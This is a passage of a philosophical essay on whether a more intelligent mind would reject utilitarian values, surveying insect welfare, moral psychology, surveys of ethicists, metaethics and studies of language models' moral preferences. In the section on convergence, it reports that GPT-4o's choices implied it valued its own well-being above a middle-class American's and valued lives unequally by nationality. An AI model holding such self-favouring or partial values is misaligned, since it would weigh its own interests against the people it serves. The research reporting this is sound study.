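In *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025), the anthropologist Webb Keane describes how people in different societies treat prey as partners, dolls as deities and chatbots as oracles. Keane thinks that cultures do, and should, differ about where to draw the line between humans and other beings, and he ends with a warning about well-meaning reformers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that whether a cow or an insect feels pain is a fact about the animal, and that a culture can thrive by its own standards while being terrible for some of those who live in it. This is a good reply to anyone who judges a practice only by whether it suits the people who follow it. But Keane could accept every fact about insect pain and still say that what people owe to insects depends on their way of life.

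### What people do with crickets

The researchers who injure insects in experiments are often the people most concerned about them. White told reporters that if crickets can have better or worse lives, people should take that into account. Britain doesn't regulate the welfare of insects in research, but Gibbons and colleagues chose a temperature that would do bees no lasting harm. Vorjans and colleagues cut off or burned the feet of 200 ants. They reused the same ants at each stage partly because using new ones each time would have meant injuring many more, which they considered unjustifiable.

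Most people give crickets much less thought. Smithsonian magazine gives an estimate of 400 billion crickets slaughtered or sold live each year. Browning and Veit put the number of farmed insects at about a trillion. The biologist Lars Chittka says that the great majority of the public, and many of his colleagues, regard insects as little more than reflex machines.

The evidence that concern for crickets increases with knowledge is weak. If it did, utilitarians could expect a very knowledgeable mind to be concerned about us. But even where knowledge and concern occur together, the reason may be that people who already care about insects are more likely to study them. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* points out, in discussing the Jain principle of non-violence towards all living beings, that Jains have avoided harming insects for many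 centuries without evidence from antenna experiments. The same scientific knowledge that helps people recognise pain in crickets also helps farmers raise them by the million.

The way humans think about and treat crickets gives little support to the idea that a greater mind would reject the utilitarian good, and no assurance that such a mind would treat humans well. People who think hard about the question disagree about whether crickets feel, how much, and what anyone should do about it. They rarely argue that a cricket's pain, if it has any, would be unimportant because crickets are simple. They recognise the cricket's interest in not being burned from their own lives, and many of them count it. A greater mind that could suffer might recognise our pain in the same way and still farm us. If it could not suffer, it would lack this common ground, and we could not infer how it would regard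 our pain from what people have learned about crickets.

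## Experiments and surveys on ability, distance and moral judgement

Any two people differ less in intelligence than a person and a cricket do, but psychologists have tested whether people who reason better reach different moral conclusions. Computer scientists have asked the same question about language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Other researchers have asked people what they think of an alien that sees nothing wrong with murder.

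### Better reasoners

Most of the psychological research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others. In one, you and some neighbours are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and the soldiers will find and kill everyone unless you smother it. In another, the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call killing the one person the utilitarian answer. According to the dual-process theory of moral judgement, people refuse because of a quick emotional reaction, which slower reasoning sometimes overrides.

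If the theory is right, better reasoners should give more utilitarian answers, and many early studies found that they did. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several of them. People who enjoy reasoning, people with more working memory and people who tend to distrust their first intuitions leaned towards utilitarian answers. When experimenters distracted people with a second task, utilitarian answers became slower in some studies and rarer in others. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* cites 2021 work by Patil and colleagues that also found a positive relationship between reasoning ability and utilitarian judgement.

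The literature as a whole is much less consistent. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* criticizes "selective citation patterns" and points to many studies that don't fit the theory. For example, if utilitarian answers come from slow reasoning, people should give fewer of them when hurried. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that hurrying them had this effect in some experiments, no effect in others, and the opposite effect in at least one. It also reports that people who think about the reasons for their choices become more sensitive to moral norms, which would presumably make them less willing to smother the baby.

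People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Someone might smother a crying baby to save everyone else hiding in a cellar because she has thought hard about those people, or because she doesn't care much about babies. People with alexithymia, who have trouble recognising their own emotions, give more utilitarian answers because they feel less concern for others. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that the answers psychologists call utilitarian lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook, and that commonsense moral ideas explain them better. Someone who would sacrifice one stranger to save five may have no interest in giving her money to strangers.

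A simpler reason these studies have little bearing on the intelligence-gap argument is that the dilemmas are about what someone should do, while the utilitarian good only ranks outcomes. A man who refuses to push can still think it would be better for one person to die than for five; otherwise he would hardly find the case difficult. So even if every brilliant person refused to push, they might all accept the utilitarian good.

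If ability does lead people towards utilitarian answers, that would slightly favour Singer's view that reason supports utilitarianism over the view that greater minds would abandon it. But the best and worst reasoners in these studies are all human, and they learned their morals from broadly similar parents, schools and neighbours. We can't infer much from a small trend among them about a mind as far above theirs as theirs are above a cricket's.

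### People who study ethics for a living

Training might matter more than ability. If it improves moral reasoning, irrelevant details should sway ethicists less than other people. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 by showing philosophers and other people the same dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's, and specialists in ethics were no less affected than other philosophers.

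Ethicists don't seem to behave better either. In 2014 Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust published a survey of American professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. On no issue did ethicists behave unequivocally better than other professors. About 60 per cent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. But 37 per cent of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as other philosophers and not much below the 45 per cent of professors in other subjects.

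Studying ethics may lead people to count animals for more, as Singer would expect, or people who already worry about animals may be more likely to take up ethics. Either way, the ethicists' opinions differed from other people's much more than their diets did. Someone who expects a greater mind to be morally better because it has thought more about ethics can't cite professional ethicists as an example.

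### Are more capable models more utilitarian?

Language models vary in ability more than people do, and researchers can ask them the same question many times. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. They wondered whether smarter models would generally be more open to utilitarian calculation.

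*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study with four OpenAI models and then varied the wording. In the simpler trolley dilemma, pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. When asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes only 14 per cent of the time, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. GPT-4o said yes every time when the question described the scenario in full, and 99 per cent of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. On those two wordings, all four models said yes at least 94 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning.

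Reasoning did make some difference on the footbridge dilemma. With the scenario described in full, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing 71 and 43 per cent of the time, and the other two never did. But the highest figure, 92 per cent, came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning, when it was asked whether pushing is permissible. When asked whether to push, it endorsed pushing at most 7 per cent of the time. Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o said yes to the original lever question 30 per cent of the time, but only 14 per cent nine days later, although the model and the question were the same, and called this "unnerving".

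The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. One is impartial beneficence, for example whether it is wrong to keep money you don't need when it could help others a great deal. The other is acceptance of instrumental harm, for example whether innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage so that more people survive. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 15 language models. Most models' answers were more favourable to impartial beneficence than ordinary people's, and less favourable to instrumental harm.

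| | Impartial beneficence (1–7) | Instrumental harm (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B (small) | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |

Impartial beneficence is the part closer to the utilitarian good, and the larger models' answers endorsed it less than the smaller models' did. This gives at most a little support to the intelligence-gap argument, because the larger models' answers were mainly closer to ordinary human opinion rather than beyond it. The scale also measures how much morality demands of people, and someone can agree that giving away her spare money would be better but deny that keeping it is wrong. All 15 models are also now old.

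Studies of other moral questions disagree about whether more capable models judge more like people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared the choices of 75 model configurations with people's choices about who should live and who should die. The distance between a model's choices and people's was proportional to the model's size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about a fifth closer. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more capable models from every major company deviated more from a human baseline, though its sample of questions and answers was small.

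### Do their values converge?

More capable models might become more alike in their moral judgements, whether or not they become more utilitarian. If minds of very different designs came to agree as they grew more capable, a moral realist could argue that they were discovering moral facts.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then estimated an average utility μ for each outcome and a variance σ² that allowed for inconsistent answers. On this method, the probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

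P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two averages are equal, for example, the probability is one half. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The utilities of more capable models were also more alike than those of weaker models.

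But they did not converge on the utilitarian good. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that the model's own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American. In utilitarian terms, it applied different multipliers to the *w*'s.

Several groups have since tested these findings. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models perform the tasks they chose, because people often say they prefer one thing and choose another. They confirmed that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models had similar tastes in questions, and all 20 disliked those that asked for an ethical judgement. Their tastes in jobs were somewhat less similar, and stronger models tended to resemble other stronger models. The study measured preferences about work, not about what makes the world better.

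Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of coherence. Someone who prefers curing a hundred people to winning a car should also prefer curing a thousand to winning it. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of comparisons without reasoning and 59 per cent with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 and 74 per cent. The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses a better version even slightly less often than a worse one, but the results suggest that time to reason matters more for coherence than size does.

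A model's values also depend on what it is doing when someone asks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no such task. The broad order of outcomes largely held, and saving a life always ranked far above getting some money. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two of the settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another, and the dollar value of a human life nearly doubled. The most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed most between settings, and the smallest changed least. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that rewording a scenario shifted models' moral verdicts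 by as much as 99 percentage points.

So Mazeika and colleagues' finding about Japanese and American lives may reflect the bare questions they asked as much as it reflects GPT-4o. A consistent utilitarian would trade otherwise similar lives one for one, whether she was writing a school essay or a Reddit post. An exchange rate that changes with the writing task doesn't reflect a considered view that utilitarians are wrong about impartiality.

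### Several copies of the same newspaper

Even perfect agreement among models would be weak evidence that they had discovered anything, because it could come from their similar training. Treating it as confirmation would be like Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because developers train them on much the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that many leading models probably learn from overlapping sets of web pages, and that developers also build them in similar ways and reward them for similar things.

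Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied when in training language models come to write alike. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, and then train it further to follow instructions and behave well. Fortier and colleagues found that the later training, which many people blame for the similarity, could reveal and amplify it but not introduce it. This suggests that models acquire the similarity from the original text or from the way they learn to predict that text.

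Later training can still change a model's outlook. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's beliefs about the world. The models rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive than people do. A version of Llama 3.1 with only its initial training gave answers within the human range on those three scales, while the finished version gave significantly more negative answers. On a second, broader questionnaire, a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the models' positions. Before the prompt, the models agreed on about half of those positions, but whether morality has a transcendent source was among the points on which they differed most. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that the eight models share training data and methods, so they can't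 be counted as independent subjects.

The same caution applies to agreement between models and people. According to *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the average values of ten leading models correlated with those of 47 people at 0.91 on a questionnaire and at 0.99 in choices between courses of action. Programs that learned about ethics from human writing would be expected to agree with people, so this doesn't show that a greater mind would keep human values. To test whether ability alone leads to some view of the good, researchers would need capable minds that had neither learned their ethics from people nor been rewarded for particular answers. It isn't obvious how to train a capable mind without rewarding it for something.

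### Could a Pentar be right?

The other line of research is about how people judge moral disagreement as the dissenter becomes less like them. Many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people believe in objective moral truths, and early experiments supported this assumption. In one, all the five- and seven-year-olds thought that two children who disagreed about whether hitting and kicking are okay could not both be right.

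Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that these results depended on who was disagreeing. People might say that January is simply a winter month until someone mentions Australia. So they asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York about two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan stabs a random passer-by to test how sharp his new knife is. Each student imagined a classmate who thought the act was wrong and someone else who thought it was permissible.

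For some students, the dissenter was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college who likes football. For others, he was a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazon tribe with a traditional warrior culture. For the rest, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Students in the same group often disagreed with one another, and the dissenter's identity accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in answers.

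To check whether American students had simply felt it was rude to criticise other cultures, Sarkissian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 students in Singapore. They found the same pattern, though it was much weaker and accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. The pattern also held when 61 students in South Carolina judged all three dissenters side by side, so people did not see it as an inconsistency they ought to correct. In another version, responses depended on who judged the act, and making the killer Algerian instead of American had little effect.

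The students were not relativists about everything. When a Mamilon thought that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, students at Duke University mostly agreed that someone had to be wrong, and their average agreement was 5.5. When he saw nothing wrong with robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, the average was 3.3. In a final study, students were reluctant to say that either side's moral belief must be incorrect, but more willing to say that one side must lack a good reason for its belief.

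On their face, these results favour the opposing view, that values depend on the valuer. The students tended to think that both sides could be right, rather than that the Pentar understood morality better than they did.

### What the alien understands

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, proposed instead that people may have assumed the Mamilon and the Pentar had misunderstood what happened. A Mamilon might take the stabbing for a rite of passage, and a Pentar that feels no pain might not know that people mind being stabbed. If so, the two judges would be evaluating different acts, and each could be right about the act it had in mind.

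When Sousa and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 615 adults online, they found a similar decline.

| Experiment | Fellow student | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 223 students | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 61 students who judged all three | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, 615 adults | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The researchers also asked whether people had assumed the dissenter understood that the victim didn't want to be harmed. Agreement fell in the same way, from 5.7 for the fellow student to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. The dissenter's strangeness still made a difference after the researchers controlled statistically for these answers, so misunderstanding didn't explain everything.

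The researchers then varied what the alien understood and felt. Every version saw nothing wrong with the stabbing, but only some understood that people find it painful and undesirable. When the alien did not understand this, 48 per cent of participants said that only the human was correct. The figure was 74 per cent when the alien understood and could feel pain itself, and 70 per cent when it understood but felt neither pain nor pleasure. The alien's understanding of human pain therefore affected participants' answers much more than its own ability to feel pain.

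The greater mind in the intelligence-gap argument would presumably know at least as well as we do that people dislike being stabbed. If Sousa and colleagues are right, most people would call such a mind mistaken if it saw nothing wrong with a random stabbing. But 23 per cent of the people who read about the alien that understood pain without being able to feel it said that the alien and the human were both correct.

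Neither group of researchers tested the intelligence-gap argument directly. They described their aliens as different from humans, and in the fuller description as extraordinarily rational, but didn't tell participants that the aliens understood ethics better. Sarkissian and colleagues asked whether someone must be wrong but not who, so students who thought only the Pentar was right would have given the same answer as students who thought only the classmate was. Sousa and colleagues left out the option that only the alien was correct because they assumed nobody would seriously choose it. They were probably right about a random stabbing, but that option is the verdict the intelligence-gap argument predicts, and people might have chosen it more often if the question had been whether well-being is all that matters.

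### What people signal by their answers

People's answers to such questions may also depend on how they want to be seen. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, suggest that people can show tolerance of disagreement by saying there is no single right answer, and intolerance by insisting on one. They found that people see relativists as more tolerant, empathic and moral, and as more desirable company, but see objectivists as more serious about morality. Which of the two makes the better impression depends on whether they share the other person's views. An objectivist who shares your views will be a steadfast ally, but one who opposes them may be a threat.

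On this account, a student who says that a Pentar could be right may be displaying tolerance more than stating a theory of ethics. People changed their answers when Moss and colleagues asked them to answer in whatever way would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when they were only told that such a person would evaluate them. Perhaps the participants didn't care what a stranger thought, or perhaps reputation influences these answers less than the theory implies. Moss and colleagues also find Sousa's explanation of the Pentar results convincing, which leaves less for their own theory to explain.

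### What philosophers believe

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They were almost evenly divided about moral motivation. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, roughly the view that someone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it, and about 39 per cent favoured externalism, which denies this.

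Majority support for realism among philosophers is better evidence for it than majority support among undergraduates would be, but still not strong evidence. People who believe that there are moral truths may be more likely to spend their careers looking for them. Some who chose realism may also have meant only that some moral claims are true, not that they are true whatever anyone thinks. Even unanimous support for realism would leave open what a more intelligent observer would think of the utilitarian good, because a realist can hold that this good is one of the moral truths.

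Anyone who accepts the intelligence-gap argument has a further reason not to rely on the survey. The argument depends on moral realism, but it also implies that human opinions about ethics, including belief in moral realism, are too limited to trust.

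## If there is a moral truth, what a better mind would find

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts to discover, and a greater mind would presumably discover more of them than people have. But the intelligence-gap argument works only if those facts also conflict with the utilitarian good, and Henry Sidgwick thought that they supported the utilitarian good.

### The point of view of the universe

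Sidgwick held that we can recognise a few moral principles as self-evident by reason, much as we recognise the axioms of mathematics. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, nobody's good is more important than anyone else's. Another is that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just a part of it. From these he derived the principle of universal benevolence, that each of us should give another person's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller or we are less sure that we can recognise it or bring it about. By this principle, a woman may feed her own child first because she knows what he eats and he is nearby, but not simply because he is hers.

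If this is right, a greater mind would accept the principle as readily as it accepts arithmetic. The principle supports the impartiality in the utilitarian idea of good, but it doesn't settle what anyone's good consists of, or whether some things are good without being good for anyone. Welfarism therefore needs a separate defense.

Sidgwick also thought it seemed just as rational for a person to aim only at her own good. The two principles conflict when, for example, a soldier can save his comrades only by dying. Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Point of View of the Universe*, he denied having successfully defended utilitarianism against egoism. So even for Sidgwick, a greater mind might be a perfectly rational egoist and still accept the utilitarian ranking of outcomes.

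### A Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) challenges the assumption that people could know moral truths. Street argues against realism about value in general, not just about morality.

Street starts from the influence of natural selection on what people value. A creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. So people nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to put their children before strangers and to return favours. Street thinks we inherit wordless tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, not the beliefs themselves. Selection acted on these older tendencies, which chimpanzees seem to share, and human beliefs grew out of them. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and the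 mothers would not hold it against them.

Realists then have to say how this history relates to the moral facts. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of them are probably wrong. Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck.

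Street argues that a person can test one value only against her other values and the non-moral facts. If nearly all her values were wrong to begin with, she would be checking mistakes against other mistakes. So even the thousands of years people have spent reasoning about their values may not have corrected the errors.

Suppose instead that evolution connected our moral beliefs to moral truth by favouring ancestors who could see what was really good. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. On her account, believing that favours deserve a return made our ancestors return them, which helped them survive whether or not the belief was true. The belief worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Adding that it was true doesn't help explain why people hold it.

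Street takes the dilemma as a reason to give up realism. If what is good depends on what valuers value, there is no coincidence to explain between our values and an independent truth. One could instead remain a realist and accept that people know almost nothing about what is good, but few realists want to.

This sort of scepticism implies that human values are mostly mistaken, but it doesn't seem to help the intelligence-gap argument, because a greater mind's values would have a history too. They would have come from selection if it evolved, or from its designer if it was designed. It would be much better than we are at noticing inconsistencies and learning non-moral facts, but it would still have to test its values against one another. Street's reply about reasoning doesn't depend on how clever the reasoner is. If her argument works against human moral knowledge, it is hard to see how intelligence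 alone would put a greater mind in a better position.

### Whether impartiality survives

Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek believe that one principle, universal benevolence, escapes the dilemma. Natural selection can hardly have favoured it, because people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children would tend to leave fewer descendants. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) also claims to resolve Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality.

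*Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (Hauskeller, 2015) quotes the two philosophers' explanation of why people believe in impartial good, which is that the ability to reason "comes as a package". Reasoning helped our ancestors solve problems that might have killed them, and the same ability lets people do advanced physics, which doesn't help them survive. It may also let them see that one person's good matters no more than another's. This argument doesn't support egoism, because evolution easily explains why people favour themselves.

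If universal benevolence comes from reason and favouritism from our evolutionary past, a mind with more reason and a different past should be at least as impartial as Sidgwick. This is nearly the reverse of the intelligence-gap argument.

Hauskeller objects that a belief isn't true just because evolution didn't directly favour it. If the belief is a by-product of our ability to reason, we don't need its truth to explain why people have it. Street anticipated the appeal to by-products. She argued that our ability to know moral truths either arose by a fluke from an unrelated ability, or arose from one that already included a simpler form of moral knowledge, whose origin then needs explaining.

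Defenders of impartiality could plausibly answer that nobody needs a special moral sense to notice that two people's headaches differ only in whose they are. But impartiality also requires judging that this difference doesn't matter, which a devoted parent denies. The main dispute is whether someone can reach that judgement by general reasoning.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which has the same title as their article, argues that egoism can escape the evolutionary objection in the same way. Evolution tends to favour creatures that look after themselves and their relatives, but a pure egoist would neglect his children. So we wouldn't expect evolution to produce pure egoism either. Crisp adds that a belief can be both useful and justified, like the belief that 7 + 5 = 12.

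If universal benevolence is a truth of reason, people should have converged on it from different starting points. As evidence of this, De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. But Crisp points out that kindness in these traditions depends largely on people's roles and on reciprocity, and that an egoist could find passages in favour of self-love in the same traditions.

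Crisp has nonetheless come to think that egoism is the weaker of the two principles. He imagines two planets, one where rational beings are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason and another where they give no extra weight to their own good. The first group seems to him more open to the charge of irrationality. He also takes seriously the Buddhist idea that there are no lasting selves, only moments of consciousness. If that is true, it is hard to say whom an egoist is supposed to favour, but it still makes sense to say that more well-being would make the world better. A greater mind might therefore discover that people are badly wrong about what they are and still accept the utilitarian good.

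### Whether the badness of pain survives too

Universal benevolence can't guide anyone without some account of what is good for people. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that the defence fails here, because the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest moral beliefs to explain by evolution. A creature that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive and leave descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits a mother's belief that she owes more to her own child, it also discredits her belief that pain is bad.

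De Lazari-Radek and Singer had suggested that if evolution explained every theory of well-being, none would be weakened relative to the others. Kahane replies with the case of cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they admire him only because of brainwashing. They should stop thinking that he is great rather than resume their disagreement. Kahane also points out that some theories of well-being would survive, because evolution probably didn't favour the view that the best life is one of ascetic contemplation or of celibate communion with God. A mind that rejected every ethical belief that evolution explains might end up impartially promoting celibacy. Its ethics would be utilitarian in form, but it would see nothing bad in suffering, which is about as alien as anything the intelligence-gap argument predicts.

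A realist can refuse to go this far and insist that suffering is obviously bad, wherever that belief came from. Kahane allows that this may be legitimate, but then the mother may insist just as firmly that she owes more to her own child. In his view, a realist can accept this argument for impartiality or keep the belief that pain is bad, but not both.

In *Evolution and utilitarianism*, Jaquet (2018) quotes a 2014 book in which de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that pain motivates people by how it feels, so a further belief that pain is bad would have had no survival value and evolution can't have selected it. Jaquet replies that the same is true of incest. Most people avoid it out of disgust, yet de Lazari-Radek and Singer certainly want to say that evolution explains our belief that it is wrong. Evolution could also have given people a dislike of pain, which then led them to believe that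 pain is bad.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, offers a more surprising defence. Perhaps animals always hated pain, but injuries didn't hurt at first. Animals that happened to find injury painful would have avoided it and left more offspring. Evolution would then explain why broken bones hurt, but not why animals mind pain. Bramble suggests that they mind it because it really is bad.

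Pain and the hatred of pain might instead have evolved together, as an efficient way of keeping animals out of danger. Bramble finds this implausible because any feeling could then have served this purpose, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a creature that evolved to hate some arbitrary feeling would probably also think the feeling deserved it.

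Street argues that pain doesn't support realism about value. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. It would be odd to insist that the sensation is still bad for him. But if it was bad only while he disliked it, its badness depended on his evaluative attitude, and realists deny that value depends on such attitudes.

Jaquet bases a compromise on this. On this view, the claim that everyone's well-being counts equally is true whatever anyone thinks, but what is good for a creature depends on its own attitudes. Evolution then doesn't undermine our belief that pain is bad for us, because it gave us the dislike that makes pain bad. Many utilitarians already hold a similar view, that well-being is getting what one wants.

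On this view, a greater mind would keep the utilitarian formula and work out its inputs by studying each kind of creature. It might tell people that they give crickets too little weight, but it could not tell them that friendship does them no good if they would still want it however much they knew. This compromise is the most promising way to keep both impartiality and the badness of pain, but it still relies on the disputed claim that a mind can discover impartiality through reason.

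### An observer who is otherwise normal

Some philosophers define moral truth by the reactions of an ideal mind. In Roderick Firth's 1952 theory, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine every experience. It has no special attachments or partisan emotions, and is consistent and otherwise normal.

In Firth's ideal observer theory, the observer's approval makes an act right, so the theory is not moral realism in the strict sense. A realist could still treat that approval as reliable evidence of moral facts that don't depend on the observer. The greater mind in the intelligence-gap argument might meet most of Firth's conditions far better than any human does, but it would fail his requirement that the observer be otherwise normal.

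That condition is important because knowledge and calm don't determine what an observer approves of. A normal human who knew exactly how a burn feels would respond with sympathy, but another observer with the same knowledge might not. Without the condition, an observer could be informed, impartial, calm and consistent, yet care only about pentagons, like the Pentar, or enjoy everyone's pain equally. We therefore couldn't assume that ideal observers would agree.

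If "normal" means normal for one's own species, an ideal human and an ideal Pentar could give opposite verdicts, and each would be right by its own standard. That is close to the view that values depend on the valuer. (Bernard Williams raised a separate doubt, about whether people have reason to adopt an ideal observer's outlook at all.)

Campbell (2018) requires the observer to be benevolent rather than normal. On this theory, moral value is whatever draws a suitable response from a spectator who is informed, rational and benevolent but has as few other characteristics as possible. A giant from Sirius could qualify as easily as a human. Requiring benevolence makes agreement much more likely, but it does so by excluding every mind that doesn't already care about others. Jaquet similarly argues that an ideal observer would have utilitarian attitudes only if the theory makes it impartial to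 begin with.

### Adding up preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, whose work Karnofsky relies on, tried to derive a utilitarian formula from weaker assumptions. His 1955 aggregation theorem has three assumptions.

1. Each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
2. The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

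A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The axioms require that a person can rank all prospects without her preferences forming a cycle, that a sufficiently small change in the odds never reverses a clear preference, and that mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which she prefers. If she satisfies them, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

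Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility, *W*, must then be

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

apart from a constant that never affects a choice. Each *u* is one individual's utility, and each *w* is now a weight, not an amount of well-being.

In outline, the proof first shows that *W* can depend only on the *u*'s. If each individual has the same utility under both of two prospects, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer must be too. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, the utility of the toss is the average of their utilities, both for each individual and for the observer. The same holds for other odds, with the average weighted by the odds. The rule that turns the *u*'s into *W* must therefore preserve these averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

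Suppose a village can afford either a clinic, which Ana wants, or a bus, which Ben wants.

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | *W* with weights 1 and 1 | *W* with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Bus | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |

An observer that gives Ana and Ben equal weight chooses the clinic. One that gives Ben more than 1.2 times Ana's weight chooses the bus. Both observers are coherent and satisfy all three assumptions.

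It isn't even clear what equal weights are. Ben's utilities could just as well be 4 and 14 instead of 2 and 7, because doubling them doesn't change what he prefers or which gambles he would accept. With weights of 1 and 1, the bus would then win by 18 to 14. To weight Ana and Ben equally, the observer has to compare how much each of them stands to gain, which can't be done from their preferences alone.

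Harsanyi thought that giving everyone's utility equal weight needed no further ethical assumption. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he asks what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, and answers that she would maximise average utility. But this gives equal weights only because it assumes equal chances. If she were twice as likely to be put in Ben's place as in Ana's, Ben's utility would get twice the weight of Ana's. A greater mind that knows it is neither Ana nor Ben would need a reason to imagine that it might be either, and a reason to treat the two as equally likely.

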